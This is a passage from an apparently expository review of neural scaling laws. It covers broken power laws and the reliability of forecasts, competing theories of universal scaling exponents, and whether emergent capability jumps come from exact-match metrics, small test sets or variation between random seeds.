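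The advantage is less consistent for predictions further beyond the fitted runs. For seven larger models from the Farseer collection, with up to 25 billion parameters, the two formulas' average errors were nearly equal, at 2.31% and 2.46%. Videau and colleagues also trained a second collection themselves. On three of its runs, which used about ten times the compute of the most compute-intensive fitted run, the new formula had an error of 0.70% and Chinchilla's had 5.17%. Three runs are too few to settle which formula is better at long range.

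The two formulas also give very different loss floors on the main Farseer data, 0.45 for Chinchilla's and 0.03 for the new one. Videau and colleagues warn against reading 0.03 as proof that the loss has almost no floor, because k and L0 can compensate for each other.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same weakness in much smaller models. They made several independent fits, each to 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

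The way the floor is fitted can change which of two network designs seems better. Normalisation layers keep a network's internal values within a stable range, and designers can put them before the main operations of each layer ("pre-norm") or after them ("post-norm"). When Lourie and colleagues fitted each design with its own floor, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than those tested. When they fitted both with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both approaches predicted results at a held-out size about equally well, so they could not use that check to choose between them.

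### Breaks in the power law

Every formula so far assumes that the exponents stay the same. A broken power law allows an exponent to change. With one break, the curve is

L = L0 + A x^(−c0) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c1·f).

Here d is the position of the break, and f > 0 sets how gradual the break is. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the excess loss falls with exponent c0. Well above d, the exponent is c0 + c1. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss follows one straight line and then bends smoothly into another.

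A break beyond the fitted range may be undetectable in the small runs. Suppose c0 = 0.05, c1 = 0.1, d = 1,000 and f = 0.25. At x = 100, the break changes the excess loss by less than a thousandth of one per cent, so no realistic experiment would reveal it. At x = 100,000, the excess loss is 37% lower than the original straight line predicts. If c1 were negative, the large model would instead do worse than predicted.

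*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several variables at once, such as parameters, data, training steps and learning rate. Its formula can also describe losses that fall and then rise again, as happens when a model overfits (learns its training data too specifically) or the learning rate becomes too high. The paper reports that the formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than its rivals on a varied set of tasks.

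Each break adds three constants to a broken power law. With only a dozen training runs, a formula with two breaks could follow random noise and still appear to fit well. A broken power law therefore needs a held-out test even more than a simple power law does, and the held-out runs should lie beyond the last break. A good fit doesn't identify the cause of a break. It also isn't evidence of a phase transition, because the curve is smooth for every positive f.

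### When a forecast no longer applies

A forecast is valid only for the training recipe used in the small runs. Zhao and Ren point out that changing the training text can change both the floor and the exponent. Testing the same models on different text is less of a problem, because Kaplan and colleagues found that this mostly added a roughly constant amount to the loss. Losses per token can't be compared directly if the software splits text into tokens differently.

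Repeating data causes a subtler failure. Good text is scarce, so laboratories may show a model the best documents many times. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures with repeated text. A standard scaling law described these models well but predicted lower losses for larger ones than they reached. In one mixture, an 850-million-parameter model saw the best 5% of documents about 16 times. Early in training it did about as well as a model whose data repeated less, but it then improved more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

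To account for this, Liu and colleagues assume that a model that sees a document R times absorbs a share 1 − e^(−rR) of its information, where the rate r depends on the model's size and the length of training. If r were 0.2, one reading would yield 18% of the information, five readings 63% and sixteen readings 96%, so further repetitions would add almost nothing. With this correction, forecasts for models of up to 7 billion parameters had an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%. But their "loss" is an average over five question-answering tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the correction would work for ordinary next-token loss.

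The optimiser and its settings also matter, particularly for small models. With only 4 combinations of settings tried at each model size, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but forecast poorly, and with 256 it forecast accurately. Larger models were easier to tune, with 28% of combinations coming close to the best loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 8% at 4 million. A laboratory that tunes its small models badly will therefore make scaling look better than it is, because part of the apparent gain comes from this difference in ease of tuning.

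Architecture changes vary in how much they affect the loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared two networks of similar total size, one with 6 very wide layers and one with 48 narrower layers, and found that their losses were within 3% of each other. A 3% difference is small for many purposes, but it is several times larger than the errors in the best forecasts, so even a modest redesign can make a forecast inaccurate.

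### How far loss forecasts can be trusted

Neural scaling laws have predicted well within a single family of models trained by one recipe. The particle-physics study supports errors below 1% at up to about 100 times the fitted compute. The published errors for language models cover shorter extrapolations, to roughly ten times the fitted compute, and range from under 1% to about 5%, depending on the formula and the set of runs. GPT-4 suggests that much longer extrapolations can succeed, but without an error figure we can't tell how accurate they are.

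This record supports only the predictive claim about loss. Forecasts thousands of times beyond the fitted runs should include the full range of curves that fit about equally well, in terms of both loss and the compute needed to reach a given loss. If that range is wide, a few medium-sized runs will usually narrow it more than many additional small ones.

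## Checking whether scaling exponents are universal

A laboratory can forecast a model's loss without knowing why the loss follows a power law. Calling the law universal, in the physicists' sense, also means claiming that different networks share the same exponents and that a theory explains why the networks' differences do not matter. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers will find such a theory, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows why the loss falls as a power law or what sets its exponents.

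### Exponents that depend on the fit

Exponents are hard to compare because their values depend on how one fits the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the loss floor roughly halved the exponent for six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent of 0.076 for model size without a floor, so it cannot be compared directly with the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348.

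Even a single set of training runs can yield several exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs separately at each model size, the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they dropped two outliers. Fitting one formula to all the runs gives 0.37. The separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error, though they used many more constants.

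### Theories that start from the data

Most theories trace the exponents to some structure in the training data. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan's version depends on the dimension of the data. Photographs of a face contain millions of pixels but vary mainly in a few ways, such as the angle of the head and the lighting. The number of independent ways in which the data vary is their dimension, d. Suppose that a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N regions and uses a linear approximation in each. The regions are then about N^(−1/d) across. For a smooth target, the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the region's width, and the excess loss grows with the square of the error. The excess loss therefore falls as

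N^(−4/d).

Doubling the parameters halves the excess loss when d = 4 but reduces it by only 7% when d = 40. The formula also gives d from a measured exponent, so an exponent of 0.076 implies that text has about 53 dimensions, and 0.348 implies about 11. To test the theory, researchers need to measure d without using the loss curve and agree on which exponent to compare it with.

Yasaman Bahri and colleagues distinguished two ways power laws arise. In the variance-limited regime, a model is already close to the best result it could reach with unlimited data or unlimited width. The remaining random variation falls in proportion to 1/D or 1/width for almost any data, where D is the number of training examples or tokens. In the resolution-limited regime, the network is still learning finer detail, and the exponent depends on the data.

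The second regime is easiest to calculate for networks whose internal features stay fixed during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that very wide networks behave this way under a standard choice of initial weights. Training them amounts to fitting a weighted sum of fixed patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures its strength in the data, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues are the easiest to learn. If the strength of the i-th pattern falls as i^(−(1+α)), the combined strength of all patterns after the n-th is about n^(−α)/α, so the data determine the exponent of the loss.

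Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved a model of this kind in which a limited number of hidden variables generate the data. The loss follows a power law in the number of parameters or data points, whichever is smaller, until both exceed the number of hidden variables. Such models show clearly how an exponent in the data can determine the exponent of the loss. But language models learn new features during training and use a different loss function, so Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the results apply to them.

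### Many small skills and a smooth curve

The quantisation model of Eric Michaud and colleagues applies similar arithmetic to skills. It assumes that prediction depends on many discrete skills, and that a network learns the most frequently needed ones first. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the excess loss after the network has learned n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the remaining skills, which falls as n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the excess loss also falls as N^(−α). The table shows the case α = 0.5.

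| Skills learned | Share of uses that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% |
| 10 | 23.6% |
| 100 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |

Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 0.5% of the remaining excess loss, so the loss curve looks smooth even if the network acquires each skill all at once.

The model also predicts how loss falls with more data. If a network needs to see a skill some minimum number of times before learning it, the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent for data should thus be smaller than the one for parameters. With the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348 for parameters, the model predicts 0.26 for data, but the refit gives 0.37. The faulty original fit agrees better with the model, with a prediction of 0.25 and a fitted value of 0.285. The mismatch in the refit counts against the simplest version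 of the model, though a version in which rarer skills need more parameters might avoid it.

The predicted exponent also depends heavily on the assumption that networks learn skills in order of frequency. In *Coupled Scaling*, a single-author preprint, Wang (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the learner skips some valuable skills. If the value of the k-th skill falls as k^(−1.6), learning the skills strictly in order, one per unit of budget, gives an exponent of 0.6. If the unbroken run of learned skills at the top of the list grows only as the fourth root of the budget, the exponent can lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on which later skills the learner picks up. Predicting the loss exponent from a power law in the data therefore also requires a theory of how the network learns.

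### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that data and network design change the coefficients of the scaling law but not its exponents. Their formula is

L = cτ/τ^(1/3) + cm/m + cℓ/ℓ + L0.

Here m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and cτ, cm and cℓ are coefficients. Training time, τ, is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Each of the first three terms has its own mechanism.

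The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. When one token is nearly certain, training must raise its score far above the others, and each further step achieves less as the probabilities approach their targets. This can produce an exponent of one-third. Let W be the overall scale of the scores, and suppose the excess loss falls as 1/W. Its slope falls as 1/W², so training increases W at a rate proportional to 1/W². W then grows as τ^(1/3), and the excess loss falls as τ^(−1/3). If the excess loss fell as 1/W² instead, the exponent would be 1/2, so softmax alone does not guarantee one-third. Liu and Gore rely on an earlier paper they co-wrote for the claim that one-third holds across a wide range of data.

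The width term comes from superposition. A network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and interfere. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference. The depth term is based on the assumption that successive layers make similar small corrections with independent errors. Averaging ℓ such errors divides their variance by ℓ. If the layers instead followed the steps of one smooth process, the error would fall as 1/ℓ³, but Liu and Gore report that the evidence favours averaging.

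The formula leads to a prediction about compute. In training that uses each text once, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, both grow as N^(1/3), and their part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The best use of compute then increases N and D equally, each as C^(1/2), and the excess loss falls as

C^(−1/6).

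With the predicted exponent of 0.167, halving the excess takes 64 times as much compute. The prediction is close to the values Barkeshli and colleagues obtained from the Chinchilla runs, 0.178 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.16 with a more flexible fit.

### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of language models with the exponents fixed. As a check, they repeated the fits with the exponents free to vary.

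| Models | Data used | Freely fitted exponents | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 of 8 models, without the earliest checkpoints | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.333 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | Data: 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.333 |
| | | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 |
| | | Depth: 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | Data: 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.333 |
| | | Parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.333 |

The exponents for time and data are close to one-third in all three families, which is the best evidence for the theory. The results for model size are weaker. The exponent for width is about two standard errors below its predicted value, and the exponent for Farseer's parameters is about three below. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated three constants (the width and depth coefficients and the floor) from only six models, and they acknowledge that this range of sizes is too narrow to be conclusive.

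The paper excludes runs with too little training because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. That is reasonable in principle, but the number of Chinchilla and Farseer runs to drop was chosen by minimising the uncertainty in the fixed-exponent formula's coefficients. Runs that disagree with the formula tend to increase this uncertainty, so the rule tends to remove them, and it removed a fifth of the Farseer runs. Forecasting runs left out of the fit would be a more convincing test.

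Liu and Gore also report that the lowest loss at each compute budget follows C^(−1/6) almost perfectly. However, they located those lowest points with curves that already assume exponents of one-third, so the agreement is not an independent check.

If the exponents are fixed, the coefficients determine how to build a better model, and Liu and Gore urge researchers to study them. But the coefficients are less certain than their small stated errors suggest. Fitting width and depth separately to the Chinchilla runs gives a best ratio of 36 tokens per parameter, while their direct fit to the number of parameters gives about 24 from the same runs. The best ratio depends on the cube of a ratio of coefficients, which magnifies small differences between fits.

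*Neural Scaling Universality* is a position paper, and it presents universality as a hypothesis that needs further verification.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data-scaling exponent from two measured properties of the text. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).

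A network cannot learn from a correlation that is weaker than the random noise in its training text. With D tokens, the noise is proportional to D^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to this noise shows that the usable context grows as D^(1/(2β)). Putting that context length into the formula for uncertainty gives an excess loss that falls as

D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013. Ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times longer and reduces the excess loss by 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their errors over most of the range tested on TinyStories and all of the range tested on WikiText.

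The theory also predicts a loss curve for each number n of preceding tokens used to make a prediction. These curves should overlap when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They nearly did for both collections. This is stronger evidence than a single matching exponent, because many curves have to agree at once. In one unexplained exception, the curves for a model of a different design trained on TinyStories matched better with β between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

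The derivation has no free parameters, in that nobody adjusts a constant to match the final scaling curve, but it still involves choices. Counting long sequences of tokens directly is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Several network designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. In WikiText, the correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. The researchers used the first rate because the usable context in their experiments fell within that range.

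The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks. In their experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether the theory holds for the largest models, which can take in more than 100,000 tokens.

### Changing only the data

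The two 2026 accounts give different exponents for data, one-third in Liu and Gore and between 0.14 and 0.19 in Cagnetta and colleagues. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. Early on, the model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions become sharp, and softmax brings the exponent to one-third.

The accounts also differ in their assumed bottleneck. Cagnetta and colleagues arranged their experiments so that the amount of text limited performance. Liu and Gore think the number of training steps is the real limit, and that more tokens help mainly because they come with more steps.

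An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by changing the statistics of the text while keeping the network and training recipe fixed. Suppose two artificial languages both have β = 0.8, but γ is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula gives exponents of 0.125 and 0.25, so with 1,000 times as much text, the excess loss would fall to 42% of its starting value in the first language and 18% in the second. Liu and Gore's theory predicts 10% for both, though the coefficients could differ.

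The predicted exponents for TinyStories and WikiText are too close for this purpose. They differ by 0.044, with a combined standard error of about 0.028. The experimenters would also have to vary the number of training steps separately from the amount of new text, and state in advance how sharp a model's predictions must be to count as late-stage. Otherwise, a supporter of fixed exponents could blame any low value on insufficient training.

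Barkeshli and colleagues have come closest to such an experiment. They trained small transformers on data ranging from random walks to web text, including artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it and text generated by small transformers. The table gives average exponents for two-layer networks trained with nearly the same recipe.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
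|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph of about 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for parameters is half as large for web text as for the random walks, which is hard to reconcile with exponents that do not depend on the data. The exponent for data changes much less across the four kinds of text, which fits a fixed exponent. But its value is about 0.5, well above one-third and even further above Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions for TinyStories and WikiText. Their formula does not apply to the two simplest data sets, because correlations there fade exponentially instead of following a power law.

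The correlations in the random walks contain no power law, yet a power law still fitted the loss much better than an exponential curve, which is only one possible alternative. A table that counts how often each node follows another would have a data exponent of 1, so the transformers improved more slowly with data than this simple method would.

Another of the web-text experiments is hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's width term. Barkeshli and colleagues enlarged two-layer networks only by widening them and found an exponent of 0.35 for the total number of parameters. If the loss fell as 1/m with width m, the exponent should have been between about 0.7 and 1. Liu and Gore could reply that their formula describes large, well-trained models, and that two-layer networks are too shallow to test it.

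The exponent may also depend on the training method. The experiment that found an exponent of 0.35 used a standard method for setting initial weights and learning rates, while the one that found the value of about 0.5 in the table used a newer method. But the two experiments also used different context lengths and batch sizes (the amount of text processed per step), so the method may not explain the whole difference.

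Evidence from other studies is mixed. Wang cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where building the symmetries of the problem into the network changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. Wang also cites a comparison of training algorithms where shared exponents with different coefficients gave more stable forecasts. Exponents may therefore stay the same under some changes and shift under others, so anyone claiming universality should specify which changes the claim covers.

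### Universality without renormalisation

Liu and Gore use the term "universality class" differently from Cagnetta and colleagues. Liu and Gore's class includes networks trained on different data, all with the same exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad range of deep networks may share an exponent when trained on the same text, but that this shared exponent changes with the text. If changing the text changed the exponent by the amount Cagnetta and colleagues predict, it would support their claim and refute Liu and Gore's.

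Neither account derives its class from the renormalisation group. Liu and Gore combine three separate arguments and define the class by the resulting exponents. They do not specify a step for neural networks comparable to replacing blocks of spins with single spins, or calculate which changes in the data such a step would make negligible.

Their arguments could still explain why some details do not matter. The average of many independent errors shrinks at the same rate for almost any distribution of errors, even without a critical point. Researchers can check the required independence by measuring whether the errors of different layers are correlated.

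Simon and colleagues use "universal" more broadly, for behaviour that recurs in different networks. For example, image generators of different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. Simon and colleagues compare such regularities to the renormalisation group and to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. The comparison to evolution implies much less about exponents than the comparison to the renormalisation group does.

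Simon and colleagues also base their case for a scientific theory on simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, on empirical laws, and on a better understanding of training settings. One success in understanding training settings is a rule for how the learning rate should change with a network's width. Researchers derived it by asking which choices keep a network learning new features as its width goes to infinity. Laboratories can use the rule to tune a small model and transfer the settings to a larger one. Simon and colleagues note that the infinite-width theory does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths.

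Simon and colleagues argue that different networks develop similar internal representations, but they cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues which found that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity. They also address the doubts that decades of work have not produced a theory and that solvable models are too primitive to explain large language models. They reply that many of the phenomena to be explained are recent, and that theories of single parts of the training process are already useful. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they do not show that the scaling exponents will have a simple explanation.

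Simon and colleagues say that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions, whereas the exponents in Liu and Gore's theory are simple fractions. Since the choice of fit can change an exponent by a factor of two, the published values cannot settle this disagreement. Simon and colleagues propose a stricter test, predicting the exponents before training from measurements of the data, the network and the training method. They credit Cagnetta and colleagues with progress towards this, but conclude that no theory can yet do it reliably across realistic settings.

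## Checking whether a capability jump comes from the metric

Scaling exponents describe the loss, which usually falls smoothly. Claims about phase transitions in AI are mostly about test scores, which can stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise steeply. Some of that steepness can come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. This is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can often re-score answers they already have.

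### Abilities that seemed to appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many of the examples at the centre of this debate. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent from smaller models, and inferred that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from those models. In their charts, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random, a change they call a phase transition.

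Eight of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting, where the prompt gives a few solved problems before a new one. The examples come from five model families (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM). One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, but PaLM did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters.

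The thresholds vary widely between tasks, and between model families on the same task. Eight-digit addition with written-out working appeared at about 9 × 10^19 operations of training compute, and success on Word in Context at 2.5 × 10^24, 28,000 times more. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues accept that the threshold is not a fixed property of an ability. This variation doesn't rule out a phase transition, because critical temperatures also differ between magnets. But physicists can relate a magnet's critical temperature to the coupling between its spins, and nobody has a comparable rule for these thresholds.

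Wei and colleagues also suggested that the metric might be responsible, because scoring only complete answers can make many small improvements look like one sudden one. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores had not improved. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

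### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this possibility into a general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They consider a family of models whose loss per token falls smoothly with size, so the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly. Exact match, a common metric, gives credit only if every token is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, a model gets credit with probability p^L. The table shows the case L = 20.

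| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from six to two while exact match remains low. A further small increase in p, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises exact match from 12% to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. If a model's errors tend to cluster in a few answers, exact match is higher than p^L and rises less steeply.

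A small test set exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with p = 0.70 would have a 92% chance of getting no question entirely right. A model with p = 0.80 would still have a 31% chance of the same result, although its true score is 14 times higher, so a chart could easily show both at zero. With 10,000 questions, the two models would get about 8 and 115 right on average, and the improvement would be obvious.

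Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, exact match jumped as the models grew. They re-scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, and found that performance improved steadily with size. With additional test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and scores fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

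Because only the scoring of the answers changed, the experiment shows clearly that the metric contributed to the jump. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth. The two largest models differ 26-fold in size with no models in between, so the four data points cannot rule out a sharp change in that gap.

### Jumps across a benchmark and in vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, using a published abruptness score that divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. For example, five models with results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 would get an abruptness score of 4, while results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 would give a score of 40. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a separate list of jumps that Jason Wei had identified by hand,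 over 92% occurred under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

The 92% is suggestive, but how strong this evidence is depends on how often the benchmark uses these two metrics. If they score most of the tasks, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Some jumps may also be due to chance. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are up to 88,000 combinations to search (the paper's estimate is about a million), so even rare flukes would produce some striking curves.

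The study also deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. In another, transformers classified handwritten characters with steadily increasing accuracy, but a jump appeared when the score required several characters in a row to be right. A third experiment repeated this with handwritten digits and a different type of network. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the usual measure shows none, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

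The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim.

### How steep a rise exact match can explain

Exact match makes a curve steeper, but how steep depends on how quickly p improves. The following calculation extends Schaeffer and colleagues' model and is not theirs. Suppose that

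−ln p = aC^(−α),

where C is training compute and a is a constant. For an answer of L tokens, the exact-match score E = p^L then satisfies

−ln E = L × aC^(−α).

The left-hand side is 2.303 when E is 10% and 0.105 when E is 90%. The first number is 21.9 times the second, so going from 10% to 90% requires compute to grow by a factor of

21.9^(1/α).

L has cancelled out, so a longer answer delays the rise but does not change its width on a logarithmic compute axis. The rise may still look more abrupt in a chart, because the delay brings the flat part of the curve into the range of models tested.

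| Exponent α | Growth in compute from 10% to 90% | Delay if the answer is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 28 million times | 47 times the compute |
| 0.3 | 29,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 480 times | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 31 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.34 | 10 times | 1.7 times |

With α = 0.3, the rise spans about 4.5 orders of magnitude, which few people would call a jump. With α = 0.18, roughly the exponent of the excess loss in the Chinchilla runs, it spans more than seven. A rise within one order of magnitude requires α near 1.3. Differences in difficulty between questions would usually stretch the rise further. Anyone who attributes a rise within one order of magnitude to exact match therefore also has to show that accuracy on individual tokens improved unusually fast.

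The three-digit addition scores discussed earlier were 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 models all trained on the same amount of text, so their compute was roughly proportional to their size. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, size grows by a factor of 13.5 and −ln E falls by a factor of 11.3, which gives an exponent of 0.93. The first two scores give 0.78, or anything from 0.66 to 0.96 allowing for rounding in the 1%. A single exponent of 0.9 fits all three scores well. With that exponent, a curve through the middle score predicts 0.6%, 8% and 78%.

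A curve without a break can therefore fit these scores, though three points are a weak test of a formula with two adjustable constants. But the fitted exponent is about two and a half times 0.348, the exponent for how excess loss on ordinary text falls with model size. If each sum has three digits and each digit is one token, accuracy per digit would rise from 22% to 43% to 93%. That curve is gentler than the one for exact match but still steep, and why models improve so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general remains unexplained.

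### Thresholds in loss

Exact-match scoring explains less about jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single letter and errors don't multiply. For these tests, Schaeffer and colleagues point to the all-or-nothing scoring of each question. The probability of the right option can rise gradually while the model scores zero on the question, until that option becomes the most likely one. But the average score jumps only if many questions reach this point at about the same model size. If the sizes vary widely, the average rises gradually.

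*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps that scoring alone does not seem to explain. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at intervals during training. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on less text. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and basic architecture. They then plotted scores on 12 tests against training loss instead of model size.

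On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Models of different sizes had nearly equal scores at equal loss. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this mixture of training text and this tokenisation.

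To check whether scoring had created the threshold, Du and colleagues used two continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option stayed flat, then began to rise at the same loss as the ordinary score. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options (lower is better), improved earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four equally common answers, a model that guesses by always being certain of option A averages 1.5, and one that guesses by giving every option a probability of 1/4 scores 0.75. Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and by that standard the threshold remained.

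The same objection applies to some of the evidence on the other side. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the charts show Brier scores divided by the number of options, in which case only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks. Another study found that models steadily raised the probability of correct options across nearly all of BIG-Bench. But they also raised the probability of wrong options, and the two probabilities diverged only late in training. A continuous metric should therefore measure whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

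Du and colleagues did not apply continuous metrics to the two sets of word problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain those thresholds. Their evidence for the two exams is hard to dismiss, but they found a corner in the curve rather than a vertical jump. The magnet's order parameter has a similar corner at the critical temperature, but that corner sharpens as the magnet grows. The curves for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters instead overlapped when plotted against loss, which counts against a phase transition if the number of parameters is the system size.

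### When only a complete answer is useful

Exact match is a better metric than partial credit for judging when a model will become useful at tasks where one error can ruin the result. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number may go to the wrong person, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. A jump in exact match matters for such tasks even if every token improves smoothly, but it isn't evidence that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people value, and say they know of no studies on whether human judgements have thresholds of this kind.

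### Several runs at each size

Most scaling charts show one trained model at each size. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. If results vary widely between seeds, a jump seen with one run per size could appear at a different size when the models are retrained with new seeds.

Suppose every run ends with a score of either 5% or 95%, and the chance of scoring 95% at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 95% between the second and third sizes. A laboratory that trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a clean jump, with low scores followed only by high ones, and the size at which the jump appears is partly luck. The laboratory has a 39% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as size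 increases.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this kind of pattern in small transformers. For each network size, they trained 200 networks with different random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. Across sizes, scores jumped suddenly for some seeds and followed an almost straight line for others.

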